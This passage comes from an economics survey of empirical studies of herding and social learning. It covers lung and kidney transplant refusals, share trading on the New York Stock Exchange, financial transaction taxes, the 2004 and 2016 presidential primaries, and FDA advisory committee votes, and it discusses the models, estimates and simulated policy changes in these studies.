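where x lists the recorded characteristics of the patient, the donor and the match, β gives the weight of each, and ε is a taste shock. Let q be the probability of high quality that she calculates from her own signal and the earlier refusals. The expected value of θ is then 2q − 1, and with the distribution assumed for the taste shocks she accepts with probability

1 / [1 + e^(−(x′β + γ(2q − 1)))].

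The likelihood has the general form given earlier, with everyone ahead of the recipient refusing the lungs before she accepts them. If nobody accepts them, it contains only refusals.

Doval and colleagues estimate that 38 percent of lungs are of high quality and that signals are right 85 percent of the time. They also estimate that hidden quality matters far more to patients than anything in the records. Their estimate of γ is 4.93, so a high-quality lung gives 9.9 more units of utility than a low-quality one. The best blood-type match adds only 0.78, and an extra 100 nautical miles to the donor subtracts about 0.3.

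A simplified version of the model shows how much of the fall in acceptance comes from learning. It assumes that all patients are alike and that the first patient accepts 21 percent of the time, as in the data. With the estimated values, the first patient accepts about half the time after a good signal and almost never after a bad one.

| Place in the queue | Belief in high quality before her own signal, if she learns | Acceptance if patients learn from refusals | Acceptance if they do not |
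|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 28% | 10% | 17% |
| 3 | 23% | 6% | 14% |
| 5 | 19% | 3% | 11% |

Selection alone produces the fall in the last column, and learning makes it much faster. In the data, 11 percent of patients in second place accept, and the full model predicts 8 percent. The full model also predicts that patients in the first 50 places would accept 57 percent of lungs, compared with the 56 percent that the recorded acceptance rates imply.

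The model assumes that each patient has an independent signal, and its fit does not confirm this. The average donor's lungs are offered to 60 patients, but the region has only nine transplant centres, so the same doctors must often judge the same lungs for several patients. One team's poor opinion could then cause a run of refusals that would be counted as learning under the model. The assumption is safer in Britain, where centres rarely judge the same organ twice.

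### Hiding refusals, sharing signals and changing the ranking

Doval and colleagues simulate several changes to the rules. In one, patients do not know their place in line and act as if they were first. In another, they see the signals of everyone ahead of them. Two others rank patients by how likely they are to accept, one starting with the most likely and the other with the least likely. Doval and colleagues report correct decisions as shares of all donors. Dividing these by the shares of high- and low-quality lungs in the simulation gives the third and fourth columns below.

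| Rule | All lungs accepted | High-quality lungs accepted | Low-quality lungs accepted | Average place of the recipient | Recipients' average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 47% | 80% | 25% | 6.9 | 2.52 |
| Places hidden | 84% | 98% | 74% | 7.3 | 1.83 |
| Signals shared | 49% | 99% | 15% | 2.5 | 2.71 |
| Most likely to accept first | 46% | 79% | 23% | 5.1 | 2.75 |
| Least likely to accept first | 49% | 80% | 28% | 15.5 | 1.48 |
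| Most likely first, signals shared | 50% | 99% | 17% | 2.3 | 2.95 |

Hiding patients' places almost doubles the number of lungs they accept, but four in five of the additional lungs are of low quality. The organisation offers only lungs that it considers medically viable, though, so some patients might still be glad to have the low-quality ones.

Sharing signals would barely change the total number of donors whose lungs are accepted, and Doval and colleagues conclude that the loss from social learning is moderate. Among 548 donors, patients would accept high-quality lungs from about 42 more and low-quality lungs from about 33 fewer, two large changes that nearly cancel out in the total. A fifth of the best lungs go unused under the current rules, compared with about 1 percent if patients shared their signals.

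The ranking of patients has much less effect on which lungs they use. Offering lungs first to the patients most likely to accept places them sooner and with patients who value them more. But it also makes each refusal stronger evidence that the lungs are poor, as in the example of the patient who is easy to please, so slightly fewer lungs find a recipient. Starting with the patients least likely to accept makes refusals weaker evidence, but placing the lungs then takes three times as many offers. Doval and colleagues favour the first ranking combined with shared signals. That ranking would give more weight to urgency and likely survival than the current rules do, and less to distance and time spent waiting.

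The simulation probably overstates how much acceptance would rise if patients did not know their place in the queue. A patient would still know that she receives the lungs only if everyone ahead of her refuses. If she takes this into account, she should be more cautious than the first patient in a queue.

The utility figures also overstate the benefit of hiding places. For each recipient, Doval and colleagues calculate the expected value of the better option, accepting or refusing, given the true quality of the lungs. This value can never be lower than the value of refusing, so it leaves out the harm to someone who accepts bad lungs by mistake. By this measure, hiding places gives the highest total utility of any rule under the current ranking, 799 compared with 692 for sharing signals and 620 for the current rules. Counting mistakes as losses would reduce the figure for hiding places most,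 because patients would accept many more low-quality lungs under that rule.

### Why do the studies disagree about waste?

In De Mel and colleagues' British simulations, removing social learning greatly reduces discards, from 40 to 25 percent for livers and from 22 to 13 percent for kidneys. Sharing all the assessments makes little difference. Doval and colleagues instead write that De Mel and colleagues, unlike Zhang, find no significant improvement in discards when they remove social learning. In all three studies, patients or centres would accept more organs if they ignored earlier refusals, but the studies differ on how many good organs people would gain by sharing what they know.

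Part of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the countries. When an American kidney reaches 34th place, many patients may have ignored favourable signals, and sharing these could reveal that the kidney is good. British queues end long before that much unused information can build up. British centres also differ more in ability than the patients in the American models, who all receive equally precise signals, so a British organ has a better chance of reaching a centre whose judgement can outweigh the earlier refusals.

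The rest may come from the models. Zhang's model allows patients to wait for a better kidney, while the other two studies do not model future offers. If patients refuse good organs because they expect better ones, those refusals have to be attributed to something else in a model without waiting, such as a high threshold or a low share of good organs. Doval and colleagues also assume that patients know only that others refused, although they report that American centres receive the reasons too. If doctors already use those reasons, there is less to gain from sharing information than the simulations suggest.

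Renal Interventions' *Most kidneys declined by patients for donor-related reasons later found viable* reports a study of kidneys that surgeons transplanted after others had refused them because of concerns about the donor or the organ. The great majority proved viable. But the study covers only kidneys that somebody eventually accepted, so medical results like these do not settle how many refused organs were good.

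A patient far down the American waiting list can no longer assume that everyone above her refused an organ, since some may never have received an offer. *Organ Transplant System ‘in Chaos’ as Waiting Lists Are Ignored* (Rosenthal, New York Times, 2025) reported that officials had skipped patients in nearly 20 percent of transplants from deceased donors the year before, six times as often as a few years earlier. The American Journal of Bioethics editorial *Out of Sequence Offers* explains that skipping can help an organ reach a willing patient in time, though it makes allocation somewhat less fair. Reaching a willing patient in time is also the argument for offering organs first to the patients most likely to accept.

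Some transplant centres also routinely pass over their own highest-ranked candidate and give the kidney to someone lower down, according to research described in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *“List Diving” Skips Top Candidates Awaiting Donor Kidneys*. A skipped patient has not judged the kidney to be bad, so researchers who use newer data will need to know who actually received each offer and who made the decision. Otherwise they may mistake a skip for evidence that the organ is bad.

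Doval and colleagues report that medical researchers have called for a randomized trial that hides patients' places in the queue from some transplant centres. The trial would show how many more organs centres accept when they cannot tell how many times an organ has been refused. To find out whether accepting those extra organs is wise, researchers would also have to compare the recipients' survival with that of similar patients who kept waiting.

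## What do estimates from share trading show?

Unlike a patient offered a kidney that others have refused, a trader can buy a share at a lower price after others have sold it. This price adjustment normally removes the reason to herd, but herding can return if the price adjusts too slowly. Cipriani and Guarino have estimated how often traders herd.

### Why a moving price discourages herding

Suppose a share will be worth either 100 or 0, with equal probability, and each trader has a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. If the price stays at 50, traders are in the same position as the farmers in the model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. After two purchases, a third trader with a low signal still values the share at 70, so she buys and a cascade starts.

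Now suppose a market maker, a dealer who trades with everyone, resets the price after each trade to the share's expected value given all the trades so far. After two purchases the price is 84.5. The third trader still values the share at 70 if her signal is low, so she sells. If her signal is high, she values it at 93 and buys. She follows her own signal because the price already reflects everything she could learn from earlier trades.

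In *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Avery and Zemsky (1998) show that this holds when traders have private information only about how some news affects the share's value. Herding returns if traders also know whether there has been any news and the market maker does not. After a run of purchases, informed traders conclude that the news is probably good. The market maker has to allow for the possibility that there has been no news and the buyers had other reasons to trade, so he raises the price by less than informed traders raise their valuations. A trader with a slightly bad signal may therefore still value the share above its price.

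### Cipriani and Guarino's model

Cipriani and Guarino turn this idea into a model that they can fit to records of trades. In the model, news raises or lowers the value of a share on some days, and on other days there is no news. Traders arrive one at a time, and each buys one share, sells one or does nothing, then leaves for good.

*Informed traders* arrive only on days with news, when each arriving trader is informed with probability μ. They know that there has been news, but their signals about whether it is good or bad may be wrong. All other traders are *noise traders*, who trade for reasons unrelated to the news, such as needing cash. They buy with probability ε/2, sell with probability ε/2 and otherwise do nothing.

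The market maker cannot tell the two groups apart. He charges buyers the share's expected value given that someone wants to buy it, and pays sellers its expected value given that someone wants to sell. Buyers therefore pay a little more than sellers receive.

An informed trader's signal s is a number between 0 and 1. Its density is 1 + τ(2s − 1) if the news is good and 1 − τ(2s − 1) if it is bad, so a signal above 1/2 is evidence of good news. The parameter τ measures how informative signals are, with 0 meaning that they carry no information. If τ is below 1, beliefs are bounded and a signal points the wrong way with probability 1/2 − τ/4.

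An informed trader buys if her signal is above some threshold b and sells if it is below a lower threshold. In between, she does nothing, because her valuation lies between the two prices. On a day with good news, the next trader therefore buys with probability

μ(1 − b)(1 + τb) + (1 − μ)ε/2.

The first term is the probability that she is informed and has a signal above b, and the second is the probability that she is a noise trader who buys. On a day with bad news, 1 − τb replaces 1 + τb. On a day without news, the probability that she buys is ε/2.

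In Cipriani and Guarino's model, a trader *herd-buys* if she buys despite a signal below 1/2 after the price has risen since the start of the day. She *herd-sells* if she sells despite a signal above 1/2 after the price has fallen. Herd-buying is therefore possible whenever b is below 1/2. Informed traders never go against both their own signal and the trend. After a rise, they value the share even more highly than the market maker does, so a good signal can't lead them to sell.

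The next table illustrates a run of purchases. A share was worth 50 yesterday, and there is a 28 percent chance that news has since changed its value, with 100 and 0 equally likely. The other parameters are Cipriani and Guarino's estimates, reported below (μ = 0.42, τ = 0.45 and ε = 0.57). The price shown is the market maker's valuation before the next trader arrives.

| Purchases so far | Market maker's belief that there is news | Price | Value to an informed trader with a neutral signal | Signal needed to buy |
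|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 33% | 52.2 | 56.6 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 40% | 55.0 | 62.4 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 60% | 63.3 | 72.1 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 89% | 82.5 | 86.6 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 94% | 89.1 | 91.4 | 0.51 |

After one purchase, an informed trader with a signal of 0.48 values the share at 55.7 and can buy it for 55.0, so she buys even though her signal is slightly bad. After three or four purchases, about a quarter of informed traders with bad signals would do the same if the news were good. But a long run of purchases convinces the market maker that there has been news, and he raises the price enough that after ten purchases nobody herds.

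This is why a herd cannot last forever in the model. At times, informed traders may all want to buy regardless of their signals, which is a cascade in the sense used so far. But trades remain informative even then, because a one-sided run of trades is more likely on a day with news than on a day without. The market maker therefore keeps learning, and the price eventually reaches the share's true value. Cipriani and Guarino use the word "cascade" only for when trades convey no information, and in that sense their model never has one.

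### From a day of trades to a likelihood

The likelihood of a day's trades has the general form given earlier, but with three states (good news, bad news and no news) instead of two. The daily likelihoods can be multiplied together because the model assumes that news is independent across days and that everyone knows the previous day's value by the morning.

The researcher works through each day's trades in order. She has to track two sets of beliefs, because informed traders and the market maker interpret the same trades differently. Before each trade, she uses both sets to calculate the two thresholds.

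The order of trades matters because each trade changes the thresholds. In the example, if the news is good, the first trader has a 40 percent chance of buying, and the fifth, after four purchases, has a 46 percent chance. In *One Day in the Life of a Very Common Stock* (1997), Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara assume that informed traders are never wrong, so in their model nobody herds and the probability of a purchase stays the same all day.

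The parameters affect the data in different ways. On days without news, only noise traders are present, so the amount of trading shows how often they trade. With the parameter values above, there is a trade in 57 percent of periods on such days and in up to 75 percent on days with news. The extra trading shows how many traders are informed, and the imbalance between purchases and sales shows how often their signals are right.

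The likelihood does not depend on how much the news changes the share's value, because the size of the change affects traders' and the market maker's valuations in the same proportion. Public announcements do not affect the likelihood either, as long as they move everyone's valuation by the same amount.

### Ashland in 1995

Cipriani and Guarino fitted the model to trades in Ashland Inc., a company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, on all 252 trading days of 1995. Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara had studied the same company using 1990 data.

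The records do not show whether the buyer or the seller started a trade. Cipriani and Guarino use a standard rule that counts a trade as a purchase if its price was above the midpoint between the market maker's buying and selling prices, and as a sale if it was below. A trade exactly at the midpoint counts as a purchase if the price had last risen, and as a sale if it had last fallen. Misclassified trades would probably make informed traders look less accurate than they were, because a correct purchase recorded as a sale looks like the result of a wrong signal.

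The records also do not show when a trader arrived and decided not to trade. There were about 90 trades a day, or one every 259 seconds, so Cipriani and Guarino add one "no trade" for every 259 seconds without a trade. This gives 149 decisions a day, of which 30 percent are purchases, 31 percent sales and 40 percent no trades.

The table compares their estimates with those they get from the same data when they assume, as Easley, Kiefer and O'Hara did, that informed traders are never wrong.

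| | Signals can be wrong | Signals are always right |
|---|---|---|
| Days with news | 28% | 33% |
| Share of these days on which the news is good | 62% | 60% |
| Traders who are informed on days with news | 42% | 17% |
| Signals that point the wrong way | 39% | 0% |
| Chance that a noise trader trades | 57% | 58% |

Many people sell on days when most of the trading suggests good news. If informed traders are never wrong, all these sellers must be noise traders, so there must be many noise traders in the model. Some of the sellers may instead be informed traders who were mistaken, if signals can be wrong. A statistical test strongly favours the version with imperfect signals, although Cipriani and Guarino warn that the test is less reliable than usual because perfect signals are an extreme case of their model.

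The difference also affects the estimated probability that a trade comes from someone with private information, a measure financial economists often use. It is 19 percent in Cipriani and Guarino's model, which allows signals to be wrong, and 9 percent if signals are always right. They conclude that the usual measure captures mainly the trades of people whose private information is correct.

The 259-second interval is a convention, so Cipriani and Guarino also tried intervals from two to seven minutes. The estimated share of informed traders varied between 26 and 41 percent, and the share of wrong signals between 33 and 40 percent. The share of trades made by informed traders with correct signals was more stable, at 30 to 34 percent. But herding depends on how easily earlier trades can outweigh a trader's own signal, so the choice of interval could affect how much herding they find.

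### How much herding was there?

Herd-buying was possible in 30 percent of trading periods and herd-selling in 37 percent. These episodes lasted nine or ten periods on average (about 25 minutes), and the longest lasted more than five hours. In a 2006 draft of the paper written with Douglas Gale, Cipriani and Guarino used data from only the first quarter of 1995 and put herding at 15 percent of trading periods.

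These figures make herding sound more common than it was. A period counts if even a few weak signals would lead an informed trader to herd. The count also includes days without news, when there are no informed traders. On such days the market maker gradually becomes sure that nothing has happened and stops moving the price. If an informed trader did arrive, she would face a nearly fixed price, as in the 1992 model, and a small surplus of purchases or sales would make her herd.

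Cipriani and Guarino therefore also estimate how many informed traders would have herded on days when the model gives a probability of at least 90 percent that there was good news or bad news.

| | Herd-buying, among traders with bad signals | Herd-selling, among traders with good signals |
|---|---|---|
| Average over days with news | 2% | 4% |
| Highest daily figure | 11% | 29% |
| Share of these days with a figure above 10% | 7% | 11% |

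The published abstract gives the same averages. They are percentages of the traders whose signals pointed the other way, not of all traders. Since 42 percent of traders on these days were informed, and these informed traders were split roughly evenly between good and bad signals, only about two of the 149 decisions on an average day with news would have been herding. Some traders would have herded in the wrong direction: 1 percent of those with bad signals would have herd-bought on days with bad news, and 2 percent of those with good signals would have herd-sold on days with good news.

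Ashland also had more herding than the seven other companies whose 1995 share trading Cipriani and Guarino analyze in their online appendix, including Duke Energy and McGraw Hill. For those companies, an estimated 34 to 44 percent of signals were wrong, much as for Ashland, but herd-buying was possible in only 18 to 26 percent of periods and herd-selling in 15 to 27 percent.

The evidence for herding comes largely from the sequence of trades. On days with news, the more purchases had outnumbered sales so far, the more likely the next trade was to be a purchase. Days without news showed no such relationship. The pattern on days with news contradicts a model in which informed traders are always right, because in that model the chance of a purchase does not depend on earlier trades.

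But trades could follow one another for other reasons. Cipriani and Guarino find that noise traders tend to repeat the previous trade. Allowing for this raises the share of periods with possible herd-buying from 30 to 36 percent, because the market maker then learns even less from a run of purchases.

Cipriani and Guarino do not make the same allowance for informed traders, who can trade only once in the model. A real investor with good news may buy a large number of shares in several small trades. Her purchases would follow one another only on days with news, the pattern that they attribute to herding. This explanation is hard to rule out because the records do not identify traders.

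### How wrong were prices?

When some traders ignore their signals, the price reflects less of what traders know. To measure the loss, Cipriani and Guarino simulated 100,000 days of trading with the estimated parameters and compared the prices with those in a market where informed traders always follow their signals. Over all days, the average difference was 4 percent of the share's expected value, and on days with news it was 10 percent. Compared with a market in which the market maker knows whether there has been news, the average difference on days with news was 7 percent.

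Avery and Zemsky had argued that this kind of herding need not distort prices, because the market maker knows that trades are less informative during a herd and gives them less weight. The two findings are compatible, because even a market maker who weighs trades correctly learns more slowly during a herd than he would if everyone revealed their signals.

However, the percentages cannot describe errors in Ashland's actual share price. The standard deviation of its daily price changes was about 1 percent. Even if private news had caused all of these changes, the estimated frequency of news implies that good news would have raised the share's value by about 1.5 percent and bad news would have lowered it by about 2.4 percent. Within the model, the price could never have been wrong by more than 3.9 percent, so it could not have been wrong by 10 percent on average.

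The likely explanation is the scale of the simulation, which the estimates do not provide because the size of the news drops out of the likelihood. The percentages make sense if bad news makes the simulated share worthless. Rescaled to the actual movements of Ashland's price, the average difference of 4 percent would be only about 0.1 percent of the share price. People who bought or sold during a herd would still have traded at slightly the wrong price, but the loss would have been small.

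### Clustering among fund managers

The standard measure of clustering in the earlier studies of fund managers comes from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992). Suppose 70 percent of managers' decisions across all shares are purchases, but for one company the figure is 90 percent. The measure for that company is the difference of 20 percentage points, minus the difference that chance alone would be expected to produce if managers decided independently.

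Cipriani and Guarino examined how much of this clustering could come from shared news instead of herding. They applied the measure to individual trades in Ashland stock and obtained a daily figure of 4 to 5 percent. The proportion of purchases differed by only 1 percent from what their own model predicts without herding.

They also calculated the standard measure for an imaginary market in which informed traders are always right and therefore never herd. The measure was 4.8 percent, about the same as for the real trades. On a day with good news, 63 percent of trades in the affected share would be purchases, compared with 51 percent in the market as a whole, because all the informed traders know the news. A study that used only this measure could therefore find as much "herding" in a market with none as in the real one.

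### What would a tax on trading do?

In 2012, France introduced a 0.2 percent tax on purchases of large companies' shares, and Italy and Spain later introduced similar taxes. Supporters hope that such taxes will discourage trading that has nothing to do with a company's value. Opponents expect them to keep informed traders away and make prices less accurate.

*Financial Transaction Taxes and the Informational Efficiency of Financial Markets* (Cipriani, Guarino and Uthemann, 2022) extends the earlier model to estimate these effects. In the 2014 model, noise traders ignore the price, so a tax would not deter them. In the 2022 model, each has a private value that makes her willing to pay a little more or less than the market maker's valuation, for example because the share offsets another risk she faces. She trades only if this difference exceeds the cost of trading.

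They fitted the model to 60 shares traded on the New York Stock Exchange in 2017. For every share, they rejected both the assumption that noise traders ignore the price and the assumption that informed traders are always right.

The 2017 study's estimates differ greatly from those for 1995. News occurs on 82 percent of days on average, and only 0.9 percent of traders on those days are informed. For a typical share, fewer than 3 percent of signals are wrong, compared with 39 percent for Ashland. These conditions should produce less herding, because the market maker expects news on most days and few traders have signals weak enough to ignore. But the 2017 study also uses a different model of noise traders and treats each second without a trade as a decision not to trade. Some of the difference may therefore come from the method rather than from changes in the market.

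The next table shows the simulated effects of a tax for two shares, one with the median estimates and one with the median estimates of the five companies for which beliefs are bounded. The pricing error is the average distance between the price and the true value, as a percentage of the difference between the share's values after good and bad news.

| Tax | Trades per day, typical share | Pricing error, typical share | Trades per day, bounded beliefs | Pricing error, bounded beliefs |
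|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,661 | 32.4% | 1,656 | 10.3% |
| 0.05% | 3,151 | 31.7% | 789 | 12.8% |
| 0.1% | 2,748 | 31.0% | 709 | 15.9% |
| 0.2% | 2,125 | 29.9% | 635 | 21.9% |

For the typical share, a tax of 0.2 percent reduces trading by 42 percent but makes prices slightly more accurate. Signals change informed traders' valuations more than private reasons change noise traders' valuations, so the tax deters a larger proportion of noise traders than of informed traders. But noise traders lose 8.3 percent of what they could have gained from trading, because some with good reasons to trade no longer do.

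This result depends on which group responds more strongly to the cost of trading. In a 2019 draft, Cipriani and colleagues estimated that informed traders respond more strongly, and concluded that a tax would make prices less accurate.

Signals are weak for the five shares with bounded beliefs, most of which are in small companies. Informed traders in these shares receive a wrong signal about 47 percent of the time. As the market maker becomes more confident about the news, a weak signal changes a trader's valuation less. Eventually, acting on even the strongest signal would earn a trader less than the tax, so all informed traders stop trading. With a tax of 0.05 percent, this happens when the market maker puts the probability of good news above 96 percent or below 4 percent. With a tax of 0.2 percent, the thresholds are 77 and 22 percent.

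The market maker then learns nothing more about whether the news was good or bad, although he can still learn from noise traders' behaviour whether there was any news. As in a cascade, the price may stay wrong. Cipriani and colleagues calculate that, with a tax of 0.2 percent, the price would remain too high after bad news 57 percent of the time and too low after good news 6 percent of the time. Bad news is harder to detect in these shares because good news is more common, so the market maker starts the day closer to the belief at which informed traders stop selling.

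## What do estimates from voting and online lending show?

The main reason for traders not to herd is that a share's price rises as people buy it. Voters who learn from earlier results face no such price increase. Researchers have estimated this kind of learning in American presidential primaries, where thousands of people vote at each step, and on committees of medical experts whose individual votes are public. Online lending records also show how each loan turned out.

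### Momentum in the 2004 Democratic primaries

American parties choose their presidential candidates through state elections spread over several months. Howard Dean led the Democratic polls before the first of these, in Iowa in January 2004, but finished third behind John Kerry and John Edwards. Kerry later won the nomination. In *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries*, Knight and Schiff (2007) estimate how much later voters learned from these early results.

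A strong candidate may win both early and late states even if voters learn nothing from earlier results. Knight and Schiff therefore use a daily survey and look at 4,084 likely Democratic voters in states that had not yet voted. Support in those states changed just after Iowa's result, which a candidate's fixed strengths cannot explain.

In Knight and Schiff's model, a voter cares about a candidate's quality, which is a common value, and also has personal tastes and tastes she shares with her state. Everyone in a state receives the same signal about quality, for example from local news, and people elsewhere do not see it. If voters had independent signals and states did not differ in their tastes, errors in the signals would average out in the first large state. Its result would reveal quality exactly, and nobody would learn anything from later states. They consider this unrealistic.

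They measure each candidate's quality relative to Kerry's. Let m be voters' estimate of it before a state votes, and V the variance of their beliefs. E is the variance of the error in a state's signal, and T is the variance of tastes across states. With normal distributions, a state's voters give their own signal the weight w = V/(V + E). If r is the logarithm of the candidate's votes divided by Kerry's, then

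r = state's taste + w × signal + (1 − w) × m.

People elsewhere expect r to equal m. They cannot tell whether a surprise came from the state's signal or from its tastes, so they only partly adjust their estimate:

new m = m + k(r − m), where k = (V + E) / (V + E + T/w²).

If tastes were the same in every state, k would be 1 and later voters would adopt Iowa's estimate in full. Based on Knight and Schiff's estimates, k is about 0.75 for Iowa. The next table applies the formula to the actual result, in which Kerry won 38 percent, Edwards 32 percent and Dean 18 percent.

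| Candidate | Expected votes per 100 for Kerry | Votes in Iowa per 100 for Kerry | Expected in an average state after Iowa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean | 255 | 47 | 72 |
| Edwards | 50 | 84 | 74 |

Edwards lost to Kerry in Iowa but gained on him in later voters' estimates, because Edwards did better than they expected. A winner can also lose ground if the margin is smaller than expected. Dean did far worse than voters expected, but he had started so far ahead of Edwards that they rated the two about equally afterward.

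Knight and Schiff use polls taken before Iowa to estimate the starting values of m and the variation in tastes. They then choose the V and E that best reproduce how the polls reacted to later results. If the polls had not reacted, the estimates would have implied that voters were already sure about the candidates or that signals were very noisy. The estimated V falls from about 3.5 before Iowa to 0.5 by Super Tuesday on 2 March, when many states voted. By then, voters gave each state's result only about a tenth of the weight they gave their own signal.

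Some of the shift after Iowa may have had other causes, such as the repeated television coverage of Dean screaming at a rally on the night of his defeat. Knight and Schiff reply that the scream would probably have received little coverage if Dean had done well, and that his lost supporters went to the candidates who had beaten expectations. But Edwards's support fell back to its earlier level within days, which would not happen if beliefs about his quality had changed lastingly.

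Voters may also have switched to Kerry because he looked more likely to beat President Bush, because they did not want to waste their vote, or because they liked to back a winner. Knight and Schiff test these explanations with survey ratings of candidates on traits such as trustworthiness, inspiration and recklessness. Most ratings moved with the model's estimates of quality, which they would not do if voters had learned only about one another's preferences. But people who like to back winners may also persuade themselves that the winner is trustworthy, so the test does not rule out a preference for winners.

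### Did early voters have five or twenty times the influence?

The 2007 draft of Knight and Schiff's paper reports that early voters had up to 20 times the influence of late voters. The published version, *Momentum and Social Learning in Presidential Primaries* (2010), reports up to five times. Much of the difference probably comes from different definitions of influence.

In their draft, Knight and Schiff measure a state's influence in two ways. They first increase one state's taste for a candidate and calculate the effect on the candidate's average vote share across all states. By this measure, Iowa has almost six times the influence of a state that votes on Super Tuesday. When they increase the state's signal instead, Iowa has about 20 times the influence.

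A signal affects a state's vote in proportion to w, the weight its voters give to their own information. The draft's estimates imply that w was between 70 and 80 percent in Iowa but only about 25 percent on Super Tuesday, so the same signal moved Iowa's own vote about three times as far. Multiplying this by the sixfold difference for tastes gives close to 20. The published figure of five is close to the draft's figure for tastes, so it is probably a slightly revised version of that measure, not evidence of much weaker learning.

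The influence of Iowans' tastes is harder to defend than that of their information, because when Iowans like a candidate for local reasons, voters elsewhere may mistake that support for a sign of quality. The 2010 article also finds that early voters' greater influence helps explain where candidates spent their advertising money.

Knight and Schiff use the draft's estimates to simulate a primary in which all states vote on the same day. Dean benefits because nobody has seen the Iowa result, and voters everywhere give more weight to their own signals. Among the states that voted before Dean withdrew, Kerry still wins the most delegates, but only 39 percent of them, so the party convention would have had to choose the candidate. In a separate simulation with only Kerry and Edwards, Edwards wins the delegate count in 11 percent of randomly reordered primary calendars.

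In Knight and Schiff's simulation of all states voting at once, Edwards beats Kerry in Massachusetts, Kerry's home state. This result depends heavily on the model. Edwards did better there than the model predicts, and Knight and Schiff attribute the difference to a favourable signal, which voters would have weighted about three times as heavily at the start of the season. If the difference came from something else, such as a good local campaign, the simulation would exaggerate its effect. Knight and Schiff warn against relying on predictions for particular states.

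### Vote splitting

A closer contest is not necessarily a better one, because similar candidates divide their supporters between them. Deltas, Herrera and Polborn (2015) model this problem, which Knight and Schiff leave out, in *Learning and Coordination in the Presidential Primary System*.

Suppose 60 percent of voters want an outsider and 40 percent want someone with experience in Washington. If two outsiders run and everyone votes at once, each may get 30 percent, and the experienced candidate wins. If states vote in turn and one outsider leads the other by 31 to 29 percent in the first state, voters in later states who want an outsider can unite behind the leader. But the leader may be the weaker of the two and have benefited from a misleading signal, and later voters cannot correct the mistake once the other outsider drops out.

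In Deltas and colleagues' model, a voter's payoff depends on the candidate's quality, the voter's personal taste and whether the candidate shares her position on a main issue. As in Knight and Schiff's model, each state has its own signal about quality. Deltas and colleagues use Democratic primaries between 2000 and 2008 and Republican ones between 2000 and 2012 to estimate how much quality and position matter, and find that both are important.

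They then simulate contests between three candidates, two of whom share a position. Sequential voting produces the highest average quality of winner and is the most likely to elect a candidate who would beat each of the others in a two-way race. A proposal to let Iowa and New Hampshire vote first, followed by four large regional groups, does almost as well, while simultaneous voting does substantially worse.

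This ranking depends on vote splitting being a serious problem, and every simulated contest includes two similar candidates. Simultaneous voting does almost as well as sequential voting only if voters care much less about candidates' positions than Deltas and colleagues estimate. Their simulations also suggest that trailing candidates stay in the race too long because they ignore the harm they do to voters who share their position.

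Vote splitting can also make a candidate appear to have momentum. Deltas and colleagues cite a poll taken a week before Missouri's 2008 Democratic primary that had Hillary Clinton at 47 percent, Barack Obama at 38 and Edwards at 11. Edwards dropped out before the primary, and Obama won with 49.3 percent to Clinton's 47.1. Obama's gain was about the size of Edwards's loss, so it could have happened even if nobody had changed their mind about Obama's quality.

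### Little sign of momentum in 2016

Clinton, Engelhardt and Trussler (2019), in *Knockout blows or the status quo?*, analysed a much larger survey, with more than 325,000 interviews, and found little evidence that voters in 2016 responded to early results. They compared changes in candidates' support after each primary with changes on days when nobody voted, and could not distinguish the two. People who should have been most open to new information did not respond more strongly than others.

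Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) says that primary candidates usually won several states in a row because those states had similar voters, and increased their share of the vote because rivals dropped out. But the Niskanen Center's *Do early primary states still pick presidents* reports that Bernie Sanders did benefit from some early wins in 2016, though not by enough to keep the race close.

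Knight and Schiff's model could produce both the 2004 and the 2016 results. In the model, a primary changes opinions only if the result is surprising and voters are still unsure about the candidates. Most voters seem to have known whom they supported by the 2016 Iowa caucuses, so even surprising wins would have had little effect on their opinions.

The 2016 survey is also much more precise. It had nearly 1,700 respondents a day, while Knight and Schiff had an average of about 28, and much of Knight and Schiff's evidence comes from the reaction to Iowa alone. The strong learning they find may therefore be specific to 2004. But early results can matter even if voters do not learn from them, because fundraising and media coverage depend on them and affect how long a candidate can stay in the race.

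### Experts voting on new drugs

A state's vote count combines thousands of people's choices, but a committee transcript records each member's vote and the order of voting. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on new drugs. Until 2007, members voted aloud in seating order. Since then, they have voted electronically at the same time.

*Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord, 2018) and later versions of the paper estimate how often committee members followed earlier votes. The data, described in Newham and Midjord's 2021 presentation, contain 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Committees voted in turn on 375 of these questions and simultaneously on 438.

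The state is the correct answer to a question, yes or no, which nobody knows for certain. Each member receives a private signal s between 0 and 1, with the same densities as in Cipriani and Guarino's model of share trading. She votes yes if she believes yes is correct with a probability above π, her standard of proof. *Expressive* members use only their own signal and what everyone knew at the start, while *herd types* also use earlier votes. Nobody knows which type anyone else is.

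Suppose yes and no are equally likely to be correct at first. With the average estimates, the first member votes yes if her signal is above 0.56. Her yes vote raises the probability that yes is correct to 84 percent. An expressive second member still needs a signal above 0.56 to vote yes, but a herd type needs only 0.27. A herd type with a signal of 0.4 therefore votes yes, though she would have voted no if she had gone first. Newham and Midjord call this a *herd vote*. It can happen without a cascade, because a herd type with a signal of 0.2 would still vote no.

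### Separating herding from shared information

Committees were unanimous on 48 percent of questions when they voted in turn and 29 percent when they voted simultaneously. After adjusting for characteristics of the questions and members, Newham and Midjord find that members were 6 percentage points more likely to match the previous vote when voting in turn.

Committee members hear the same presentations and discuss them before voting, so they often agree without herding. Newham and Midjord estimate the precision of members' information from simultaneous votes, which herding cannot affect. They estimate the proportion of herd types from the exact order of sequential votes. The initial probability of yes can also differ between questions, for example with the FDA reviewer's opinion.

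Unrecorded information that all members share would increase agreement under both voting rules, so it would make their signals look more precise than they are, but not necessarily make herding look more common. A change in the discussions after 2007 could still distort the comparison, since discussion matters. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, use transcripts to estimate a different model of these committees and find that deliberation significantly improves their accuracy.

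| | Herd types use Bayes' rule | Herd types treat every earlier vote as independent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of members who are herd types | 48% | 52% |
| Average standard of proof | 58% | 59% |
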